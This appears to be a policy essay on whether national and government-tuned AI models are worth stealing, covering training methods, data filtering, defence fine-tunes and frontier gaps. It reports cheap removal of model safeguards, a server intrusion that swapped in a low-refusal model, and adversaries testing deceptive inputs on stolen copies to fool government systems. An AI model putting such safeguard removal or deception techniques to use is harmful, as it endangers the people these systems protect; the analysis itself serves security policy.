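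But thieves have to compare stolen methods with published ones, just as they have to compare a stolen model with a free one, and national developers publish a lot. Anyone can copy NAVER Cloud's published method of making a model shallower and wider, which in a small test model cut the computation for a long text by 13.7 percent and allowed training on 15 percent more text in the same time. The company left out the exact thresholds of its quality filters, which its staff set by inspecting Korean web pages by hand and adjusted separately for blogs, wikis and other sources. In a sample, the first stage of filtering removed roughly 90 percent of raw pages, and only 1.36 percent passed the stricter second stage. The thresholds and the trained filters would save a rival months of work on a Korean model but would be of little use for a Turkish one.

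Methods for the later stages of training are more tempting to steal because they need less hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to improve freely available base models. A thief who takes a national lab's method for fine-tuning an old version of Llama, along with the training examples, can reuse both on the newest free model, so the lab's weights may be less useful to the thief than either.

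The thief may not need access to the server either. The experts RAND consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff management as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from hobbyists up. If an idea fits in a few sentences, someone can give it away in a conversation at a conference. RAND therefore rates security for insights on a separate scale, and mentions that an organisation might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. A developer that publishes its weights but not its methods would have reason to protect the methods more.

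### Copies without safeguards

During development, a model exists for a while without refusal training, and some developers also make copies with weakened refusals to test what the model can do. OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, were running with reduced refusals for a hacking evaluation. Such pre-mitigation versions seem like an obvious target for criminals.

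If a model's weights are public, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing a withheld version without safeguards, because anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers removed them for a few hundred dollars or less. A thief often doesn't have to spend even that. Tse and colleagues point out that once a skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, unskilled people can download it. Sometimes the developer has already published a version that wasn't trained to refuse. Apertus comes with its base models, and Sarashina2-8x70B had no instruction tuning when SB Intuitions released it.

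An incident in November 2026 shows how available these copies are. Prime Intellect runs open-weight models for customers who don't want to run them on their own machines. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced one copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its servers with a version modified to refuse less. For about 53 hours, customers whose requests went to that copy got answers from the modified model. The company later tested it on three sets of harmful requests:

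| Test | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

In total, refusals fell from 600 of 653 requests to three. Scores did not change on two capability tests, one of difficult science questions and one of tasks that involve using tools. This suggests that the modified model was about as capable as the original, though two tests can't rule out some loss elsewhere.

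The intruder was skilled enough to get into a company's servers and used a file that was already free online. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded customers' requests or reached other systems, and hasn't given a motive. This was tampering, so it is weak evidence of what thieves look for. But it shows that someone who wants a current model without refusals can get one without stealing it.

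The pre-mitigation version of a private model also offers a thief little extra, because anyone who has the released version's weights can remove its safeguards just as easily. A closed model's safeguards are effective because outsiders don't have the weights, which a thief gets by stealing any version.

### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

An exception is when the published model is safe because it never learned dangerous material. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and trains the model not to share it. If a developer instead removes the dangerous material from the training data before pre-training begins, the published weights lack that knowledge, and a thief might want a private version that has it.

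*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's training data unfiltered. For others, they removed documents that contained terms related to biological threats, in some cases only after a small classifier had confirmed that a document was about the subject. The strictest filter removed 8 to 10 percent of documents, and filtering with the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

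The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biology related to weapons, they did little better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps.

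Someone who can run 10,000 training steps can run more, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the data. Assembling good text on the subject is expensive and takes expertise. The documents a developer has filtered out are therefore sensitive, because they are a ready-made collection of what the model lacks. The researchers published both the filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the removed documents. A developer who filters seriously should probably guard those documents more closely than any of its checkpoints.

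A withheld version trained on unfiltered data would have an advantage over the published, filtered version that a thief couldn't recreate for a few hundred dollars. But the thief would compare it with every free model. If another developer has published a stronger model without filtering its data, the withheld version is worth no more than any other private checkpoint. It is valuable only if the best free models are all properly filtered, or if it is better than the free unfiltered ones.

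Neither condition is easy to meet at present. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs do some basic filtering, but this may not achieve much. When OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it removed only about half the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data hadn't been cut in that way. They found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than expected from its general ability.

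Filtering also has gaps that reduce what a thief would gain from an unfiltered copy. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool may be enough for some purposes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists its usefulness against hacking as an open question, because the skills that attackers and defenders need overlap so much. Developers want their models to write and repair code, so few are likely to remove knowledge of software flaws from the model they publish and keep it only in a version they hold back.

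### Models trained for worst-case tests

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI made versions that were more dangerous than anything it would publish. Other people could train the model for harmful purposes once the weights were public, so Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how far such people could get. They trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to comply with harmful requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model of that quality from scratch.

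Even with OpenAI's own training methods, the test versions fell short overall of o3, a closed OpenAI model released a few months earlier. In biology, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lost on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, but the researchers tested its competitors' ordinary releases, without giving them the same special training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged the test versions to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI released gpt-oss and kept the test versions private.

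If a developer releases one version of a model and keeps another private, a thief can't easily reproduce the private one. Stealing it would save the thief the training, the expert data and the skill needed to make it. It is worth at most what it would cost to remake from the free weights, which might be a few million dollars for a thief with OpenAI's resources. Most thieves couldn't make it at any price, so its value to them is limited by how much more it can do than the best free model. By that measure, a version of gpt-oss that trailed o3 in 2025 is a much less attractive target in late 2026.

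No national developer is publicly known to have made a worst-case version of its model, or to have published a carefully filtered model while keeping back an unfiltered version. The nearest case is *Deep Ignorance*, in which the British state took part. Its models were small and weaker than other free models of their size, and both the filtered and unfiltered versions are public. NICT's research with SB Intuitions includes ways to detect and suppress inappropriate outputs, but that work doesn't require a model trained to be dangerous.

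That may reflect how far behind most national models are. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing a necessary step before releasing a frontier open-weight model, but want only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluations, for models well below the frontier. If a weak model can't be made more dangerous than models that are already freely available, its developer learns little from building an expensive test version. A national programme close enough to the frontier to need the test would also have to protect the test version. It could avoid most of that work by recording the scores and deleting the test version's weights.

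## Models tuned on government and defence data

Some models may be worth stealing even when a better general model is free, either for what they learned from their owner's files or because their owner relies on them. These are mainly models that governments tune for their ministries, police and armed forces.

Governments also have reasons to give sensitive work to a weak model. 유 (2026), in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표*, reports that concerns about security and control of data limit the use of foreign AI in South Korean defence, which gives local companies an opportunity. A domestic model may therefore handle documents that the defence ministry would never send to a foreign chatbot. But processing a document does not store it in the model's weights, so a thief who takes only the weights could recover its contents only if the model had also learned them in training.

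### Secrets that a model looks up and secrets that it learns

Organisations that use AI on secret documents usually keep the documents out of the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an analyst types a question, the system searches a private library that holds only documents the analyst may read. It passes the relevant passages to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's weights don't change. Operators often set these systems to delete the question and answer when the session ends. Ask Sage, which sells such systems, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US government agencies in April 2026.

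Someone who stole the weights from a RAG system would get none of the documents. If the model was also published, the marginal value of the theft would be *−C*, as with Apertus. The document library is the better target, and its owner can guard it like any other archive. According to VentureSquare's *Cryptolab Receives Minister of Defense Award for 'Encryption RAG'*, the company Cryptolab supplied South Korea's defence ministry with a RAG system that keeps its data encrypted as an extra layer of protection. Cryptolab specialises in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

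The alternative is to train the model on the documents. Each document then changes the weights slightly, and a thief may be able to extract some of the text from them. Agencies may accept that risk because RAG gives the model only the passages that a search finds, so the model can miss a link between two reports if the search finds only one of them. A model trained on the whole archive might make the connection, and it would have learned the agency's jargon. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." If the agency gives the model too little data, the model can't do its job.

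Training also mixes secrets that agencies keep apart. An intelligence agency lets each analyst see only the files their job requires. A library can enforce that rule by checking who is asking, but a set of weights has no such check. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. A model trained on everything might reveal them. For a foreign spy agency, this mixing would make the weights a better target than almost any single employee's account, since one file could contain fragments of more archives than any one employee may read.

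A model's weights also end up in more places than an archive, because the model has to run wherever people use it. Naver Cloud wants to build a defence platform around its HyperCLOVA X models. Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, reports that the company plans to connect central military data centres to smaller ones on frontline bases, on ships and in mobile command posts, so that the AI keeps working when the connection fails. An enemy who captured a command post could take the computers. With RAG, the army could have limited the documents stored there to those the unit needed, but it couldn't send a unit only part of what a trained model had learned.

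A system can also move from one kind to the other. A ministry might start with RAG and later train the model on staff's questions and the answers they received, some of which quote secret documents. German mentions a similar risk with commercial models, whose providers may keep uploaded documents in a temporary cache or use them in later training. A government that relies on the separation therefore has to keep its usage logs out of the training data for every later version.

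### What governments have said about their models

France has come closest to announcing that it will train models on military data. Army Recognition reports that the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement and had signed a memorandum with Mistral the previous March. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) lists the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service among the bodies that can use Mistral's models. Mistral said it would run its systems on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune models on defence data for specific operational needs.

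By Mistral's own account, some defence data will go into the weights. But "defence data" could mean anything from maintenance manuals to intelligence reports. Marchandon doesn't say how secret the data are or which model Mistral will tune, and neither does Mistral AI's short note, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). The note lists four research themes, and two of them, robotics and embedded systems, suggest that some models will run inside equipment that an enemy could capture.

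South Korea has revealed more about its data, and the details are less alarming. On May 14, 2026, the defence ministry, the science ministry and SK Telecom signed a memorandum on adapting the company's national models for military use. SK Telecom said it would compress A.X K1 and its successor, A.X K2, and train them further on "defense-specific data". The memorandum covers "publicly available defense data", and DigitalToday also refers to open data, but neither account makes clear whether all the training data will be public. The models are also meant for closed military networks. 서울신문's *AI가 이끄는 전쟁… 국내 기업 ‘국방 AX’ 경쟁 불붙었다* (2026) describes a small defence model from SK Telecom that can run on a network with no outside connection, which would make remote theft harder.

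By July the company had produced three models for the ministry. In its announcement of A.X K2, SK Telecom describes them as quantised versions of A.X K1, which store each weight less precisely to save memory and run faster. The ministry and the company plan to deploy them across the army, navy, air force and marine corps. SK Telecom doesn't mention any training on defence data at this stage, and the original is free to download from its *A.X-K1* page. If quantisation is all the company did, a thief who stole one of these models would get a compressed copy of a model that anyone can already download for free. That could change, because DigitalToday reports that the partners plan to keep improving the model with more training while the military tests it.

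Other South Korean systems keep secrets in a searchable document store rather than in the model itself. *RAG를 활용한 국방 데이터 검색 AI 구축 사례 연구* (정, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions from defence documents entirely within a closed military network. 국방전산정보원, the defence ministry's computing agency, says it built a military finance chatbot from a small open-source model on its own chips. It reports 90 percent accuracy in tests, with a target of 95 percent, but it is unclear from this account whether the model was trained on financial records or looks them up.

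South Korea's most sensitive training data may belong to a civilian project. 서 (2026), in *SKT·업스테이지, '사이버 보안 특화 AI' 개발 맞손…보안 9개사 참여*, reports that SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage formed a group in August 2026 to bid for the science ministry's cybersecurity model, which they planned to build on their existing national models. Nine security firms would contribute data from their own operations for training, and one of them, SK Shieldus, monitors about 10,000 customers. Such records could show which defences an organisation uses and how attackers got past them. If the group won and trained the model as planned, the weights would contain information from those records by design, although the firms could first remove names and other identifying details.

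The Swiss canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus to translate confidential documents, but the model may not have been trained on any. A model can translate a document without storing it, and this one could have learned from public laws and court rulings, which Switzerland publishes in several languages. If the canton instead trained it on old confidential documents and their translations, a thief might recover parts of them. CNAS doesn't say which texts the canton used.

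Stealing the weights of Oman's Moein or Singapore's Phoenix, a model for public safety, would expose government secrets only if the developers had trained the model on internal records, such as correspondence or past cases. Both look like natural targets because of who uses them, but neither needs that training to do its job. An assistant for civil servants can look up internal rules in a document library, and a police model can search case files in the same way. Moein's weights are closed, but that alone doesn't show that it was trained on internal records.

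### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The clearest public plan to train models on classified data is American. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could use such data to train military versions of their models. A US defence official, speaking on background, expected the training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks. The magazine itself warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. The Pentagon didn't comment. The report is therefore good evidence that officials see a benefit in such training, but not that they have acknowledged the risk.

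The plan included several precautions, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials also wanted to test the models first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

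These precautions mostly protect the documents during training. Afterwards, some of their information would also be in the weights, which the military would have to guard wherever it used the model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises the concern of Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, that staff without the right clearance might get secrets out of a shared model. He thought the information was unlikely to become public, because only the military would use these versions. Someone who stole the weights could try to extract the same secrets without supervisors or access logs.

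Later reports show AI spreading quickly through the US military, but none shows that a company has trained a model on classified data. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of August it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these versions are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. In September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) called the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", but tuning can mean anything from adding military vocabulary to changing what a model refuses to do. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War,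 lists RAG among the features of the platform's Gemini, so at least one of the models looks up information.

The companies' contracts are less conclusive. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies could receive sensitive information, including test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis. A company could use what it learned from a briefing to refine a model without training on the underlying classified documents. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

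These American models are at or near the frontier, so thieves would want them even if they contained no secrets. A trailing French or South Korean model would be valuable mainly for its training data.

### Using a copy to predict or mislead its owner

A thief can also use a stolen copy for practice, as in the earlier example of the border agency's visa model. The copy is useful for this even if its weights contain no secrets, so keeping documents in a separate library doesn't remove the motive to steal the model.

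A stolen copy of a model is better for predicting the output of a system that sorts or summarises outside text than one that advises officials using a secret library. The weights largely determine how the first kind of system handles a text, so an adversary who supplies the text can test it on the copy beforehand. The advice also depends on documents the thief doesn't have. A copy would show how the model tends to reason from given facts, but the thief would have to guess the facts.

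An adversary can gain from predicting a system's outputs even if it can't feed the system anything. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If such a system decided how secret each document is, a foreign agency with a copy of it could learn which subjects the system tends to rate too low, then look for documents on those subjects where security is weakest.

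Military command systems would be harder to exploit. 강 (2026), in *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌*, reports that South Korea's defence ministry invited bids in 2026 to put a defence-tuned language model into command and control. Groups led by the arms maker LIG D&A and by Hanwha competed. An enemy can't type questions into such a system, but sensors can pick up its vehicle movements and radio messages, which the model may then summarise. With a copy, the enemy could test which deceptions changed the summary most. It would still have to guess how the sensor data reached the model, and a commander has other sources of information. The possible gain is large, but the copy would be a much less reliable guide than it would be for visa applications.

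A model that detects cyberattacks is easier to practise against, because attackers supply much of its input. The South Korean security firms planned to test their model in their commercial products and monitoring centres, and the group wanted to combine it with AI agents that block threats automatically. Each failed attempt on a live network could alert the defenders, but an attacker with a copy of the model could test attacks privately. Any attack that got past the copy might also work against many customers who relied on the same model. Of the projects described here, this one would give a thief the strongest combination of reasons to steal the weights, since they could contain sensitive records and help the thief avoid detection.

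Any copy becomes less useful when the owner changes the system. The owner can change the model's instructions, its filters and the people who check its answers overnight, because these are all outside the weights. Governments may also replace the model itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. He wanted several suppliers because the leading model changes so often. A spy who had copied one of Anthropic's models in the spring would have learned little about most of the systems analysts were using by autumn. A government that depends on one domestic model can't switch as easily, so a copy of that model could stay useful longer.

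### Whether the public base model is close enough

An adversary may be able to practise attacks on a government model without stealing anything, because the model's base is often public, as A.X K1 and Apertus are. 남 (2026), in *[현장] 국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"…비용·데이터 장벽 극복* reports that South Korea's defence ministry also prefers to tune proven commercial models, which it considers more realistic given its budget and schedule. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pre-training does, so weaknesses that the tuning didn't address may remain. If the base misses details in long documents, the fine-tuned model probably does too. Researchers have also repeatedly found that inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, including models that share no weights with it.

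But a modified model can resemble its base in most respects and still behave very differently in an important one. The altered copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Prime Intellect's servers seemed as capable as the original but refused almost nothing, so predictions based on the public version about how it would treat harmful requests would usually have been wrong. This is an extreme example, because someone had changed the model specifically to stop it refusing.

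Governments may want similar changes. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for a version with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released by the US government. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract contains no such clause. If a military did get such a model, outsiders couldn't learn from the public version what the military's version would refuse. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on a border agency's past decisions has learned which applications the agency rejects, which outsiders couldn't learn from the public base model.

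The value of an exact copy over a free approximation depends on how much more often it leads to success. Let *n* be the number of times the adversary can use what it has learned before the owner changes the system, and let *w* be the worth of each success. Let *p(copy)* be the chance that an input prepared on the stolen model works on the real system, and *p(base)* the same chance for an input prepared on the public base model. Then, for this use alone,

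*marginal value = n × w × (p(copy) − p(base)) − C*

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a smuggling ring wants to get 20 visa applications, each worth $50,000, past the agency's model. If inputs prepared on a stolen copy work 90 percent of the time and those prepared on the base model work 60 percent of the time, the theft is worth 20 × $50,000 × 0.3, or $300,000, before costs. If inputs prepared on the base model work 85 percent of the time, the figure falls to $50,000. That would still cover the cost of a break-in by one professional hacker, which RAND puts at up to $10,000, but not a crime syndicate's million-dollar operation. The ring might also learn about the real system from earlier applications that failed, which would further reduce the value of the stolen copy.

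An adversary can raise *p(base)* by training the public model on material like the owner's. This would be easiest if the South Korean models are trained only on open defence data, because an adversary could collect much of the same data and approximate the fine-tune. It still wouldn't know which documents the developers chose or how long they trained the model on them. Past visa decisions or security firms' records are much harder to imitate. A government can also make the approximation worse by not saying which base model it used, although the style of the model's answers may reveal it.

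The owner can estimate *p(base)* before deploying a system by finding inputs that mislead the public base model and trying them on the fine-tune. If most work, keeping the tuned weights secret does little to stop an adversary from misleading the system, and the government would do better to fix the weaknesses or keep a person in charge of the decision. If few work, the tuned weights give an adversary an advantage that the public model doesn't, so the government has a reason to guard them even if they contain no secret text.

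## Models that may come close to the frontier later

Another reply to the sceptics is that a national programme that isn't worth robbing in 2026 may be worth robbing in 2028, and a government that starts on security only then may need several more years to finish. This justifies spending money now only if some national programmes are on course to catch up and security takes longer to build than catching up does.

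### Programmes that aim for the frontier

The number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and Consensus Drift says Japan, India, Germany and South Korea have from-scratch projects aimed at the frontier. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's effort, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce. India hosts 11 national AI projects of all kinds, more than any other country that CNAS tracks, and four of them are computing programmes added in the first half of 2026. The European Union has its own project, OpenEuroLLM.

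Most of this is still plans and early models. South Korea offers better evidence because it runs its programme as a contest with outside testing. The science ministry began with five teams in 2025, dropped two in January 2026, and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. In August it dropped Motif too (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). The ministry plans to choose two finalists at the end of the year (Herald Economy, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*, 2026).

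The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the four models. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reports their Intelligence Index scores, shown here beside the August scores of three free models.

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (free, June 2026) | Z.AI | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (free) | Alibaba | 52 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 |
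| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 |
| GLM-5 (free, February 2026) | Z.AI | 28 (estimate) |

If Artificial Analysis didn't change the index between these tests, all four Korean models beat the best free model of February, but none matched the best of June. GLM-5.1, from April, would score in the low forties. On that basis, the three surviving teams were roughly four to six months behind the free models, and Motif was two to four months behind. Free models were about four months behind the frontier, so the Korean teams were perhaps six to ten months behind it. Few other national programmes are anywhere near as close to the frontier.

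Motif 3 scored higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, but the ministry still dropped its maker because expert and user assessments counted for 60 of the 100 points. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company objected and asked for the detailed scores. If a government makes its security rules a condition of funding, it can lose the power to enforce them on the country's most capable model when it stops funding the team that made it.

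Europe's best attempt is Large 4, from Mistral. Mistral is a borderline national developer, since France's armed forces use its models but the state isn't known to have paid for this one. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained the trillion-weight model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral opened a preview on October 6, 2026 and published the weights later that month, after three more weeks of training.

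Large 4 narrowly leads the free models at coding, according to figures from Mistral, its maker. It scores 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 40 percent for GLM-5.3. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project would accept the model's code, it scores 19.7 percent against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Mistral's chart for defensive security shows two free models ahead, with 56 and 57 percent to Large 4's 51, although Mistral advertises a lead there too. Large 4 trails the frontier by a wider margin. In 78 percent of comparisons, graders who didn't know which model had written the code preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4.

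### Whether the gap is closing

The Korean ministry said in August that the gap between its teams and the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. It may have, but the contest's scores can't confirm it because the ministry changed the tests. LG led the first round with 33.6 of 40 benchmark points. In the second round, no team reached 30, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, and LG came last on the Intelligence Index.

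The teams' own accounts also don't show whether their models will come close to the frontier. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, and scored an average of 32.2 percentage points higher on 14 benchmarks. Frontier models were improving too, so this gain doesn't show whether A.X K2 narrowed the gap. 임우형, the co-head of LG's laboratory, conceded that its progress might look modest and said that LG had to build much larger models because small ones couldn't close the gap.

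Computing power gives a gloomier picture. Suppose that the computing power used to train frontier models grows by a factor *f* each year, and a national team's by a factor *g*. Then each year

*team's share of frontier computing power = last year's share × g / f*

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put *f* at roughly 5. The Korean government raised its support from about 768 chips to about 1,000 between the first and second halves of 2026, which makes *g* about 1.7 over a full year. At those rates, a team's share falls by about two-thirds every year.

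The same researchers estimate that better methods triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year, so the frontier's effective computing power grows about fifteenfold a year. A team that benefits from the same methods, but whose hardware falls behind by another factor of three each year, falls about five months further behind annually. This estimate is rough because it extends a single half-year's increase, ignores chips that companies buy for themselves (as SK Telecom did), and assumes that ability depends only on computing power and methods. A late starter can also narrow the gap by copying published work or distilling stronger models.

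The absolute amounts are small too. The 1,000 chips seem to be for each team, since the ministry values its support at 40 billion won per team for six months, which would be a very high rent for a third as many chips. Even so, 1,000 chips provide about 180,000 chip-days over six months, while Mistral used about 240,000 on chips of the same generation for one model.

The leading few national models have come close to the best free models, but the Korean teams, at least, are probably falling further behind the frontier in hardware. Scores are the better guide to which models are worth stealing now, while computing power better indicates which will be worth stealing in two years. On that evidence, a Korean team could build a model slightly better than the free models of 2028, but it would need far more chips to match the American companies.

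It may get them, since the ministry is considering separate support for frontier-level models and will decide whether to continue the current contest beyond its third stage. A large enough order of chips would make the calculation above out of date.

### The fear of being cut off

Governments fund these efforts mainly because they worry about losing access to foreign models. That worry became concrete on June 12, 2026, when, according to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

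Experts from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty five days after the order. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the Stanford FSI memo that followed, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm, more at an American "kill switch" than at what the models could do. It argues that the episode strengthened the case for national AI.

Access can also shrink without a dramatic order. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that American companies now release some models only to approved customers, partly for safety and partly to stop distillation. It cites a report that the US Treasury secretary told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. A country given access as a favour has to consider that it may lose that access.

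It is too early to measure how the June order affected national programmes. The yearly doubling of from-scratch models began long before the order, and the CNAS count stops at the end of June. South Korea's review of frontier-level support came after the order, but the ministry attributed it to growing global competition. The order probably helped people who already wanted a national model to win arguments about funding.

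A country that fears a cut-off also has a reason to build something other than a frontier model, since it needs a model good enough to keep hospitals and ministries running. The Stanford memo describes most domestic efforts as cheaper models suited to local languages. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national laboratories, but it too advises them to improve on the free models and serve as a fallback, without trying to compete with the American companies. A laboratory that succeeded at this would have a model slightly better than the best downloadable substitute, and if it kept the weights private, the model would start to be worth stealing.

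The essay's main historical example is POSCO, the South Korean steelmaker. The World Bank advised against the project in 1969 but described the company as the world's most efficient steel producer in 1981, which shows that outsiders can be wrong about who will catch up. However, POSCO needed more than a decade to do so, in an industry where a good mill stays competitive for years, while a national AI programme has to catch competitors who replace their best product every few months.

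### If free models stopped improving

A national model could become worth stealing even if it got no closer to the frontier, because its value to thieves also depends on how much better it is than the models they can download. If companies stopped publishing strong models, the best downloadable substitute would stop improving while private models continued to improve.

There are reasons to expect this. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a company that spends billions on a model can't easily recover the money after giving it away, and that governments may not tolerate free models above some level of danger. Meta has kept Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba closed its flagship models for a time. In July 2026 Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. (The same article describes how Hugging Face,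 investigating the break-in at its own company, turned to the free GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused to analyse the malware.)

The supply of open models has held up since then. Ferrari writes that Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai on July 17 and presented China as a provider of public goods in AI. Within days Alibaba promised to publish its next flagship model. Meta may also have partly reversed course, since Mistral's October charts include a model called Muse Spark Open. The model scored 6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it added little to what a thief could already get.

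An American ban on downloading Chinese models would probably matter less to thieves than a change of policy in Beijing. The strongest free models are Chinese, and someone willing to break into a laboratory won't obey a download ban. Chinese models also help Western developers train their own. Ferrari notes that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its open-weight model Inkling with some help from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, progress on free models from other countries might slow too.

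Even then, the files already published would remain available. A from-scratch programme five months behind the best free model would need about five months at its old pace to overtake it, and its private weights would gain value only after that. Programmes that fine-tune free models would stall because the models they build on would stop improving. So the only national projects whose weights could gain value are the two-fifths that train from scratch, minus those that keep publishing their weights. A government would have time to notice the change and respond, but not to build a high-security data centre from nothing.

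### What a thief could take now and use later

The argument so far concerns models that don't exist yet, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to steal the present ones. A stolen weights file is most useful on the day of the theft and doesn't improve afterward. Encrypted messages are different. Spies sometimes copy ones they can't read, hoping to break the code in ten years, because the secrets may still be worth having by then.

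A stolen model loses its value quickly. On the August version of the Intelligence Index, the best free model of February scored 28 and the best of June scored 53. That 25-point rise in four months is more than enough to erase a stolen model's lead. Mistral's preview was overtaken even sooner. By the company's own account, the version that opened on October 6 scored 28 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the version it gave away three weeks later scored 41 percent. Secret documents in a model's weights may keep their value for longer, but that value doesn't depend on the programme's progress towards the frontier.

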